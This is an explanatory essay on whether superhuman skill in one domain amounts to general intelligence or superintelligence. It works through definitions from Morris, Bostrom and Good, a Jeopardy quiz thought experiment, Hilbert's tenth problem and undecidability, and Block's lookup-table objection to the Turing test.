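# Does superhuman performance in one domain count as general intelligence?

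## What do "narrow", "general" and "superintelligent" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and succeed at a wide variety of tasks, including tasks the learner never prepared for. Psychologists study it in people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether machines have it or could have it. Both have to decide how to classify a performer who is far better than everyone else at one thing and unremarkable, or useless, at everything else. Chess programs are one example. Another is an imaginary quiz contestant who answers every question in one category correctly and does no better than an average player in the others. Is this contestant superintelligent, generally intelligent, or just very well informed about one subject?

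People disagree partly because they use the same few words differently. "Domain", the least confusing of these, means a bounded set of questions or tasks, such as chess positions or the history of one country. More confusion comes from the words for how good a system is and the words for how many things it is good at, because people tend to conflate the two.

### Depth and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) distinguished performance from generality in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. At the lowest performance level for AI, "Emerging", a system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next three levels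 are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. At the highest level, "Superhuman", the system outperforms everyone.

Morris and colleagues gave the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, their highest rating for performance but classed both as "narrow". They classed ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as "general" but gave it their lowest rating for performance. ChatGPT's rating is now dated, but the examples show that a system can be high on either performance or generality and low on the other.

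An ability profile, which lists a system's scores in many domains separately instead of merging them into one number, makes this easier to see. The figures below are invented, and each is the percentage of adults whom the performer beats. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems in the same way, but on ten broad mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, instead of everyday domains.

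| Domain | Chess program | Quiz contestant | Weak generalist | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| History of one country | 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Writing a letter of complaint | 0 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Learning an unfamiliar card game | 0 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

The number of domains the contestant covers depends on where one sets the bar. At 50, the contestant clears it in all five domains, the chess program in one and the weak generalist in none. At 20, the weak generalist also clears it in all five. At 99, the contestant clears it in only one, like the chess program. The contestant is therefore general at the ordinary level and narrow at the superhuman level. Both can be true because Morris and colleagues define breadth relative to a level of performance. The contestant's generality comes entirely from the four ordinary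 scores, which without the history score are those of a normal adult.

The number of domains a system has mastered depends on how domains are divided. Nobody would count driving a red car and driving a blue car as two domains, but *Jeopardy!*, the American television quiz, is harder to classify. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) lists it with chess and checkers as a game in which a machine, IBM's Watson, had beaten the best human players. The quiz's clues cover history, literature, sports, geography and pop culture, so anyone who divides domains by subject will count it as many.

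Some critics think the contrast between narrow and general is too crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as a yes-or-no property. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and would drop the terms "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" altogether. They argue that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, and that any way of listing all the possible goals and environments and weighing them against each other would be arbitrary. They are probably right that any such list would be arbitrary, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce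 a profile of abilities to a single score. It matters much less for the contestant, because one quiz category is a small item on any sensible list.

### Superintelligence

Writers usually trace the idea of superintelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good wanted the definition to cover all intellectual activities because designing machines is one of them. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. That step requires superhuman ability only in machine design, which a machine that surpasses people at everything would have, but one that surpasses them at chess might not.

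Bostrom's definitions are a little looser than Good's. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) reserved the word for an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people "in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not regard them as intellects, and in many fields, such as real-time conversation, they do much worse than a single brain. In the definition most people now quote, from his 2014 book, a superintelligence is an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

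Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" leaves room for a few gaps. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, illustrates the definition with a hypothetical system that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains. A system that beat them in only one of the 20 would not qualify. Some gaps are unavoidable, since in tic-tac-toe, for instance, a person who plays correctly never loses, however clever the opponent. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, handles such cases by separating "strongly superhuman" performance (better than all humans by a significant margin) from "optimal" performance (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence has to reach one or the other in every cognitive domain.

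In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom observes that many machines and animals are already superhuman in narrow domains: bats are better than people at interpreting sonar, calculators at arithmetic and chess programs at chess. None of them is a superintelligence, and Bostrom contrasts them with machines that have enough general intelligence to stand in for humans "across the board". So "superhuman" can describe performance in a single domain, while "superintelligent", in the standard sense, describes a whole range of abilities.

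Recent usage keeps the breadth requirement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to have superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It explicitly excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain. It also sets a much higher depth requirement than Bostrom did, since its ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on one problem.

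### Why "general" does not mean "human-level"

"General intelligence" is a name for whatever lets humans learn far more kinds of things than other animals can. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have neither instinct, yet they can learn to build both, and they have also built skyscrapers and developed the theory of relativity, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them. Chimpanzees, with brains about a third the size, learn far fewer kinds of things. Because humans are the one clear example of general intelligence, people often use the term loosely to mean "about as clever as a person".

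But how widely a mind can learn is separate from how well it performs. The two occur together in humans, but might not in a mind of a different design. A machine like the weak generalist in the table could learn as many kinds of thing as a person can but do nearly all of them worse. Human performance also depends partly on abilities that evolution gave people for walking, throwing and outwitting one another. A mind without these might look clumsy or naive and still be general. Humans are not perfectly general either. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is in an objective sense the simpler problem.

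The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, also separates general intelligence from human-level intelligence. He describes AGI as an abstract notion that is "not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings", and thinks researchers concentrate on the human level because it gives them a concrete target. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling.

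Some writers still equate general intelligence with human-level intelligence, sometimes by explicit definition. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" as shorthand for *human-level* AGI, by which they mean the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose terms Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt, reserves "strict AGI" for a system whose behavior on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. In Schneider's looser sense, a being is generally intelligent if it can combine material from different domains and respond flexibly to new situations. Many animals would be generally intelligent in this sense without meeting the strict standard.

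### Names for the one-domain case

A system that is superhuman in only one domain is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. People have not settled on what to call it, and they disagree about whether the name should include the word "superintelligence" at all. One option is "narrow superintelligence", meaning performance far above any human's in only one or a few domains. This contrasts with "general superintelligence", which Bostrom simply calls "superintelligence". Another option is "savant system", meaning a system that is superhuman in some domains and at or below the human level in others. Morris and colleagues use "Superhuman Narrow AI", which avoids the word "superintelligence".

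Writers also use "savant" in different ways. Sotos applies it to any computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, so a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor both count. Schneider has chatbots in mind. These are much broader than a chess program and far ahead of people at some things, but when Schneider was writing they were behind people at things as basic as counting. Schneider also groups savant systems and superintelligences together as "hyperintelligence". A machine with the quiz contestant's profile would be a savant for Sotos, but it fits Schneider's usage less well because being ordinary at everything else is not a deficit.

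The word comes from "savant syndrome", in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date across several centuries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic because others have so often used it to stereotype them.

### Knowledge, skill and intelligence

All these terms describe how well a system performs and over what range, but not how it works. Morris and colleagues leave that out on purpose, because they want to define AGI by what a system can do and not by the process behind it. Much of the argument about the quiz contestant is about that process, though, so discussing it requires three more everyday words.

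Knowledge is having the answer, for example that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Skill is being able to do a particular kind of task well, such as long division or touch-typing. Intelligence, in the sense that matters most for the word "general", is being able to work out what to do when nothing you have memorized or practiced covers the case. Someone who reads the rules of an unfamiliar card game and is playing sensibly after twenty minutes is showing intelligence. If the same person plays that game ten years later without much thought, they are mostly showing skill.

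Psychologists describe roughly this contrast with two standard terms from Raymond Cattell. Crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge and skill, while fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason flexibly and solve unfamiliar problems. Cattell's usage differs slightly from everyday speech, in which people often don't count knowledge as a kind of intelligence.

AI researchers disagree on the same point. François Chollet, who studies how to measure intelligence, argued in 2019 that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure skill, not intelligence. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes the argument, with enough training data, a developer can give a system skill without necessarily giving it any general ability to reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more permissive. They regard intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and both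 of Cattell's kinds of intelligence contribute to that capacity.

Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the word "intelligence", fluid intelligence may matter more when the term is "general intelligence". General intelligence includes success at tasks one has not prepared for, and stored knowledge helps little with those. Morris and colleagues disregard process, but they still list learning new skills among the tasks that a general system must be able to do. The contestant's perfect category plainly shows crystallized intelligence. How much fluid intelligence it took depends on whether the contestant remembered the answers or worked them out.

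## What does the Jeopardy thought experiment ask us to imagine?

In the thought experiment, a quiz contestant faces a board like the one on *Jeopardy!*, with six categories of five clues each. One category is the history of Austria, and the contestant answers every question in it correctly, then does so again on another night with new clues.

"Every question" has to mean every question that could come up under the heading, since plenty of people get all five clues in a category right on a good night. On that reading, nobody can beat the contestant at Austrian history. Most real cases are less clear. The forum post *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia, which did better than three of the four radiologists in a 2017 comparison. It is unclear whether CheXNet was superhuman when one radiologist still beat it, or whether it would count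 as superhuman if that radiologist had since retired. A perfect score avoids these problems, but it isn't enough to make someone superhuman, since a diligent twelve-year-old can be perfect on the capitals of Europe. The category also has to be too large or too hard for any human expert to master.

Even so, the contestant may well lose the game. If an average player knows half the answers, and we ignore the race to the buzzer, the contestant gets all five clues in Austrian history and about 12.5 of the other 25, for a total of about 17.5. A rival who knows 60% of the answers in every category gets 18. The game illustrates how extreme knowledge of one subject can coexist with ordinary knowledge of the rest.

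Adding up clues is only one way to combine abilities. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* has a toy model in which a mind has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is their product. Scores of (10, 10, 10) give a power of 1,000, (20, 20, 5) gives 2,000, and (100, 5, 5) gives 2,500. If all three minds took equal effort to build, the most lopsided one would give the most power for that effort. But this result depends on multiplying the scores, and if a mind were only as strong as its weakest ability, (10, 10, 10) would come first. The quiz contestant is an easier case, because being ordinary in the other categories is much better than scoring 5. On any sensible rule, the contestant is at least as capable as an average player, and the dispute is over how much the perfect category adds.

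A quiz also leaves out many parts of intelligence. Each clue takes a few seconds, so the contestant never has to work on a problem for months, notice that the plan was wrong, and start again. The show's writers choose the questions, so the contestant never has to decide what is worth finding out. A right answer earns the money whether or not the contestant can explain it. The most serious omission is learning, because general intelligence is largely the ability to learn. Average scores in the other five categories show that the contestant knows about as much as most people in those subjects, but not how fast the contestant would master a new one. We naturally assume that a human contestant learns at a normal rate, but we have no basis for assuming the same of a machine.

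### What counts as a question about Austria

How we judge the contestant depends heavily on which questions the category includes. The strictest rule admits only questions whose answers somebody has already written down. Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy* gives a typical clue: Maltese borrows many words from Italian but developed from a dialect of which Semitic language? The correct response, "What is Arabic?", can be found in any reference work on Maltese.

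To answer every clue about recorded facts correctly, the contestant needs an enormous memory and enough command of English to work out what each clue means. Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, points out that some clues are so vague that only the category determines which of several answers is right, while others contain puns or hints. But average players can handle such clues too. The contestant differs from them only in memory, and so seems more like someone who has memorized a very long book than like a superintelligence.

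A looser rule also admits questions that require inference, where the answer follows from known facts even if nobody has put those facts together. One *Jeopardy!* clue, in the category "US Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, with O'Hare and Midway. An encyclopedia will have both facts, but a player who has never seen them together has to think of cities with two airports and check the names.

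Inference can also draw on knowledge from far outside the category. MIT Technology Review's *A worthwhile contest for artificial intelligence* (2011) discusses the clue "It's where Pele stores his ball," from the category "Rhyme Time," whose answer is "What's a soccer locker?" Linking Pelé to soccer is easy, and so is finding the rhyme. The hard part for a computer is having the information that athletes keep their belongings in lockers and identifying it as relevant.

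Questions about Austria can require other skills, which makes it difficult to keep the contestant ordinary at everything else. Answering whether Maria Theresa, who died in 1780, could have sent a telegram requires some history of technology. Working out how many days separated two battles takes arithmetic. A question about how much money a Viennese baker takes in 1780 by selling 17 loaves at 23 kreuzers each mentions Vienna, but it is only a multiplication. The show's writers could turn any sum or logic puzzle into a question about Austria in this way, and a contestant who got all of them right could not be average at arithmetic or logic. The writers must either ban such questions, which means deciding how much reasoning the category may contain, or accept that the contestant's perfect score will extend to other categories.

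So "one domain" can be much wider than its name suggests. *Narrow AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes large language models as fairly general because "the domain of text is large". A quiz category called "Text" could include nearly any question a person can type.

The loosest rule allows questions that nobody has yet answered. Many such questions in history are hopeless. If two ministers went for a walk in 1810 and neither left a record of the conversation, no amount of intelligence will recover what they talked about. A contestant who always got such questions right would have to be clairvoyant. In mathematics, though, the answer to an open question may already follow from things people know. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It was still open in September 2026, when the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved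 a weaker version in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, the mathematician Alexander Mangerel had proved the weaker version in 2024 only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming another unproved conjecture.

With open questions, the host has no card with the right answer on it. A contestant who says that Goldbach's conjecture is true could be right just by guessing, so to earn the point, the contestant has to produce something that others can check, such as a proof. This restores some of what the ordinary quiz leaves out, though a proof need not explain much. In November 2026 mathematicians were racing to check an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. Garud (2026) reported in *KI soll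 berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* that the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages in a form for human readers, and that even its originator did not yet fully understand it. A human proof emerged during the checking, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

Once someone publishes the answer to an open question, that answer becomes a recorded fact. "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" would have been an extraordinarily hard clue in October 2026, at least for a contestant who had to supply the proof. By December, a contestant could get it right by reading the news. Because the clue is the same in both months, a tester can't tell what a right answer shows without considering what information was available to the contestant at the time.

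A contestant who is right on every question in one category might have memorized the recorded facts, or might be able to settle every open question in mathematics. The second contestant would have a far better claim to be called superintelligent, at least narrowly.

### The woman behind the curtain

In January 2014 the legal scholar Tim Wu published a related thought experiment in The New Yorker, *If a Time Traveller Saw a Smartphone*. An educated visitor from 1914 questions a woman behind a curtain and has to judge how intelligent she is. She is an ordinary person with a smartphone, but the visitor doesn't know about the phone. With it, she can recite any passage from the Bible or Shakespeare, solve hard sums in seconds, speak many languages with an odd accent, and describe almost any place on Earth as though she were looking down on it. When the visitor asks how God can be both good and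 omnipotent, she gives elaborate theoretical answers. The visitor concludes that humanity has become superintelligent.

The woman covers a very broad range of subjects but a narrow range of tasks, because nearly all her answers are things she looks up or has the phone calculate. So there are at least two ways to define a domain, by subject matter and by kind of task, and Wu's visitor notices only the subject matter. The quiz contestant is confined to a single subject, but if the category includes inference, the questions can involve many kinds of task.

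Alan Jacobs, replying in The New Atlantis, argued that the illusion would last only as long as the visitor stuck to the script. If the visitor asked for clarification, wondered whether the woman had presented the arguments fairly, or mentioned relevant passages in Aquinas that she had left out, the conversation could suddenly stop. Jacobs called such thought experiments "pointless and useless" because they allow only questions that calculation or a database search can answer. One reader replied that this is exactly why they are useful, since they reveal where people's ideas about intelligence are confused.

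The reader has the better argument, at least about the quiz. Jacobs's objection is a good reason not to test intelligence with a scripted quiz, but the quiz case stipulates what the contestant can do and leaves open what to call it. The detail about follow-up questions is also out of date, since a woman with a 2026 phone could pass them on to a chatbot.

Wu's case also raises the question of who deserves the credit. Another of Jacobs's readers compared the claim that phones have made people more intelligent to the claim that cars have made them faster. Without cars, most people today are probably slower than their ancestors. A third reader noted that other people had written everything the woman found on her phone. The title of *The Reverse Turk*, a skeptical commentary on Wu, recalls the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside, whereas Wu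 hides a machine behind a human. Wu acknowledged a "nagging sense" that these auxiliary brains are not quite part of us, but concluded that people with such tools have become different creatures that now evolve through technology.

The quiz contestant has no phone and must answer from memory. If the category contains only recorded facts, the contestant deserves credit for remembering them but very little for discovering them, because historians did that work.

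### Can perfection stay inside one category?

The baker question used a story to bring arithmetic into the Austrian history category. Some categories leave no room for this. For example, chess endgames with only a few pieces have a finite number of positions, and a computer can work out the correct result of each. A contestant could learn them all without learning anything about Austria.

"Does this equation have a whole-number solution?" sounds just as narrow. The equations contain only whole numbers and unknowns, combined by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Mathematicians call them Diophantine equations, after Diophantus of Alexandria, who studied them in the third century. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 25 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 4. But 3*x* + 6*y* = 10 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of 3 and 10 is not. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for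 a procedure that would decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a whole-number solution.

No such procedure exists. *Undecidability in number theory* (Koenigsmann, 2013) gives a compact proof, which begins with computer programs. Some programs eventually halt, while others run forever. Suppose one program could always determine whether any given program halts. It could then be used to build another program, *H*, which reads the text of any program and halts exactly when that program would run forever on its own text. If *H* were given its own text, it would halt exactly when it runs forever, which is a contradiction. So no program can decide, in every case, whether a program halts.

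A program can, however, list the cases that do halt. It runs the first few programs on the first few inputs for a few steps, then more programs on more inputs for longer, and prints each combination that finishes. Every halting case eventually appears. The list doesn't solve the problem, because a case that hasn't appeared yet may appear later or never. Koenigsmann calls a set "listable" if a program can print out its members in this way.

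The theorem that connects programs to equations is named after Yuri Matiyasevich, Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam. Davis conjectured it in 1953, and Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. According to the theorem, for every listable set of whole numbers there is a Diophantine equation with a parameter *t* that has a solution exactly when *t* is in the set.

Each combination of a program and an input can be given its own code number. The codes of the halting cases form a listable set, so by the theorem they have an equation. When the code of a program and input replaces *t*, the equation has a solution exactly when that program halts on that input. A program that could decide whether any such equation has a solution could therefore also decide whether any program halts on a given input, which no program can do.

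Koenigsmann adds a stronger result. There is a single equation with a parameter, and a method that takes any program meant to solve the problem and finds a value of the parameter for which the program fails. So whatever program was the contestant, the show's writers could construct a clue that it would get wrong or never answer.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that even a machine that is not an ordinary computer would almost certainly do no better, however intelligent it was. As far as physicists know, a quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although perhaps extremely slowly. Any physical machine would then have the same ultimate limits as an ordinary program. Fox treats this as a well-supported belief about physics that nobody can strictly prove. If it is right, no physical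 machine could be a perfect contestant on whole-number equations.

### Rewriting a question as an equation

If such a contestant existed anyway, their answers would settle other questions too. Goldbach's conjecture is a good example because part of the rewriting is simple enough to do by hand.

A number is composite if it is the product of two whole numbers that are both at least 2. So *n* is composite exactly when *n* − (*x* + 2)(*y* + 2) = 0 for some *x* and *y* from 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let C(*n*) stand for the left side of that equation, with new unknowns each time it appears. The ways to split 8 into two numbers that are at least 2 are 2 + 6, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4. For 8 to be a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, each of these must contain a composite number.

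Two standard tricks turn this condition into one equation. A product is zero if either factor is zero, which takes care of "or". A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, which takes care of "and". The result is:

(C(2) · C(6))² + (C(3) · C(5))² + C(4)² = 0

This equation has no solution. Since 3 and 5 are both prime, neither C(3) nor C(5) can be zero, so the middle term is always positive. This confirms that 8 is not a counterexample, as 8 = 3 + 5 already shows.

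A larger even number has more splits and needs a longer equation. Covering all even numbers at once requires a single equation, with a fixed number of unknowns, that covers every split however many there are. Building it by hand would be very hard, but the theorem guarantees that it exists. A program can go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, test all the splits of each, and print any counterexample it finds. The counterexamples therefore form a listable set, so some equation with a parameter *t* has a solution exactly when *t* is a counterexample. If *t* is treated as one more unknown, the equation has a solution exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false. A contestant who correctly replied "no solution" would have settled the conjecture, which dates from 1742.

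The same method works for any claim that all whole numbers have a certain property, provided that a finite calculation can check each number. *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) lists several such claims, including the Riemann hypothesis and the claim that 0 = 1 cannot be derived from the usual axioms of set theory. The original question need not be about numbers. *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018) includes the four-color theorem, which is the result that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match.

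The category covers most of mathematics, even though its name sounds narrow. A program can search through every possible proof from a given set of axioms and halt if it finds a proof of a chosen statement. Whether the program ever halts can be stated as a question about an equation. The perfect contestant could therefore tell us whether any precisely stated mathematical claim has a proof from those axioms.

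Having infinitely many questions is not enough to make a category this wide. If the category asked about real-number solutions instead of whole-number ones, fractions and numbers such as the square root of 2 would also count, and there would still be infinitely many equations. But the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a procedure can decide whether each of these equations has a solution. The real-number category is also fairly wide, because coordinates turn the points and lines of elementary geometry into equations. However, its equations cannot express in general whether a program halts, and a program can answer every question in the category correctly.

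### Why superhuman skill usually stays put

The argument from equations applies only to a perfect or nearly perfect contestant. A program that could answer every equation humans have ever written down, but failed on others, would be superhuman by any reasonable standard. We still could not rely on it to determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

Even a contestant who is perfect in the equations category but ordinary in the others would need someone to translate problems into and out of equations. The equation for Goldbach's conjecture does not look like the conjecture, so the contestant would say "no solution" without realizing what the answer meant. In practice, translation has not given mathematicians a shortcut either. *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* points out that the translated equations are even more complicated than the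 original problems. Instead, proving the original problem can help with the equation. For example, the proof of the four-color theorem can be used to show that one particular, very complicated equation has no solution.

Some mathematical questions are also hard to fit into the scheme. One is whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A program can keep finding such pairs, but no finite calculation would show that a given pair was the last. *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (2023) discusses two major open problems in number theory that nobody had yet shown to be equivalent to the unsolvability of an equation. Questions of fact, such as the population of Vienna, need data that somebody must first collect and put into the equation.

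Commenters on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* had a similar argument about prediction. One held that every prediction problem reduces, in principle, to predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, so there is really only one "area". The post's author replied that humans do not learn to deal with each other by predicting bits. Both points are correct. Such a reduction shows that one ability would be enough if somebody translated every problem into bits, but the translating may be harder than the predicting.

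The game of Go shows that extreme skill can be confined to one category. Fox's list of failed predictions about machines includes one from 1997 that no machine would ever beat a Go professional of the ninth dan, the highest rank. AlphaGo did so in 2016 using specialized methods, and it could do nothing except play Go. Some people had expected superhuman Go to require general intelligence.

Its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In the forum discussion *Is Superintelligence Here Already?*, one participant argued that if a human became far better than everyone else at all three games in a couple of weeks, people would call that person superintelligent. They probably would, partly because they would expect someone who learned that fast to be good at many other things. We have no such reason to expect this of AlphaZero,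 and the thought experiment assumes that the quiz contestant is ordinary at everything else. Another participant replied that mastering three games is more general than mastering one, but still far from what "superintelligence" usually means.

Go is self-contained, so a program can master it without learning anything else. The board has a finite number of positions, the program only has to play better than people, not perfectly, and no one knows how to ask a Go program about Maria Theresa. Recorded facts about Austria are also self-contained, since a contestant could know all of them and still be hopeless at arithmetic. But if the show's writers can also ask about a Viennese baker and include any sum they like, a contestant can no longer master the Austria category without being good at arithmetic.

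## Could every answer simply be stored?

Suppose the contestant who never misses a clue about Austrian history has a list of every clue the show's writers could ask, with the correct response beside each one, and just reads out the responses. The audience couldn't tell. A list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output is called a lookup table, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether something that answers from one could be intelligent.

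### Block's machine

The argument began as an objection to the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. The computer passes if interrogators guess wrong often enough. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass without thinking in the ordinary sense, by looking up each reply in a "dictionary" that covered every possible situation, including everything said so far.

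The philosopher Ned Block gave the full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He rejected the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than other people.

To build Block's machine, a large and clever team starts with every series of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. The number of these is enormous but finite. The team keeps only the ones that read as a conversation in which the second party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. To choose the replies, the team might decide what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

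When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types. Yet Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows is its programmers'. If so, two systems could behave alike in every situation that might arise, even though only one was intelligent. Block uses "psychologism" for the view that the internal processing makes this difference. On this view, Martians with a psychology very different from ours could still be fully intelligent, as long as they didn't work like the tape machine.

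Block also describes a chess player, Jones, who takes on two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, a superb result for an amateur. A colleague told Block that the story was true. Jones looks like a chess genius until we learn the method, which shows that the games are no evidence of Jones's intelligence.

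### How big would the table be?

A complete table for a quiz would need an entry for every string of characters that could appear as a clue. Allow 30 symbols (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks) and clues of 100 characters. There are 30 choices for the first character, 30 for the second, and so on, which gives

30¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁸

possible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even with one entry on each atom, the table would fill 10⁶⁸ universes.

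Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and leaving them out makes the table much smaller. A table of conversations would still be far too large, because the possibilities multiply with every turn. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

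McDermott (2013) arrives at a much larger number in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. An interrogator who may type up to 500 characters, mostly words from a list of the 10,000 most common, can choose from more than 10³⁶⁷ messages at each turn. For an interview of about 50 exchanges, McDermott puts the table at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Multiplying the figures gives more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

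### Storing one category

A contestant needs one reply to each quiz clue, and that reply doesn't depend on the previous clue, so the number of possibilities doesn't multiply from turn to turn. Big Think's *I.B.M.’s Watson Not So Impressive* calls even the whole of *Jeopardy!* "a very constrained domain", with short clues and answers that are usually names. For many of the clues Watson got right, a simple Google search of Wikipedia returned the correct answer as its first result.

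A rough calculation, with invented but generous numbers, shows how much this helps. Suppose there are ten million recorded facts about Austrian history that somebody might ask for. If a clue has ten places where the writer chooses among four expressions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, clues for each fact, and about 10¹³ clues in all. At 120 characters for each clue and its response, the table takes up about 1,200 terabytes. That is about 300 times the size of Watson's library, which held 200 million pages in four terabytes, according to Wikipedia's *Watson (computer)*. A table that size is expensive to store but fits easily in a data center.

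Nobody would store every clue separately, because storing each fact once takes only about 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. But a machine that stored only the facts would need enough skill with language to recognize that a million different sentences refer to the same fact. A human contestant already has that skill, and so would have to remember only the ten million facts rather than 10¹³ clues. This makes it more plausible that only memory sets the contestant apart.

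Storage becomes much harder once clues combine facts, as the clue about Chicago's two airports did. Ten million facts can form about 4 × 10²⁶ groups of four. Even if only one group in a million made a sensible clue, the table would need 40 million times as many entries as before. Arithmetic questions raise the same problem. If the Viennese baker can sell any ten-digit number of loaves at any ten-digit price, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ versions of the question. A contestant who gets all of them right is almost certainly multiplying.

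Some domains that require reasoning from humans, such as chess endgames with few pieces, are small enough to store every answer. But in general, the more a category lets the question writers combine things, the less likely it is that a perfect contestant is looking up answers in a table.

### Does an impossible machine prove anything?

Nobody could build Block's conversation table in our universe. In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that this makes the objection harmless. It shows only that a machine could pass the test without thinking in an imaginary world where an astronomically large table fits into a computer's memory. That would matter if Turing were defining thinking, since a definition must hold in every possible world, but he was offering a practical criterion that only has to work in the actual one.

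Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without intelligence, even in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible and the tapes fitted inside a human head. Block is right about the definition, but the test still works in practice, as Copeland argues, because someone who meets a machine that can converse about anything for an hour can safely conclude that it isn't using a complete table.

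Copeland's defense doesn't apply to the quiz, because it depends on the table being too large to exist. A table of recorded facts about Austria is small enough to build, so a company could make an unintelligent machine that answers every question in this narrow domain perfectly.

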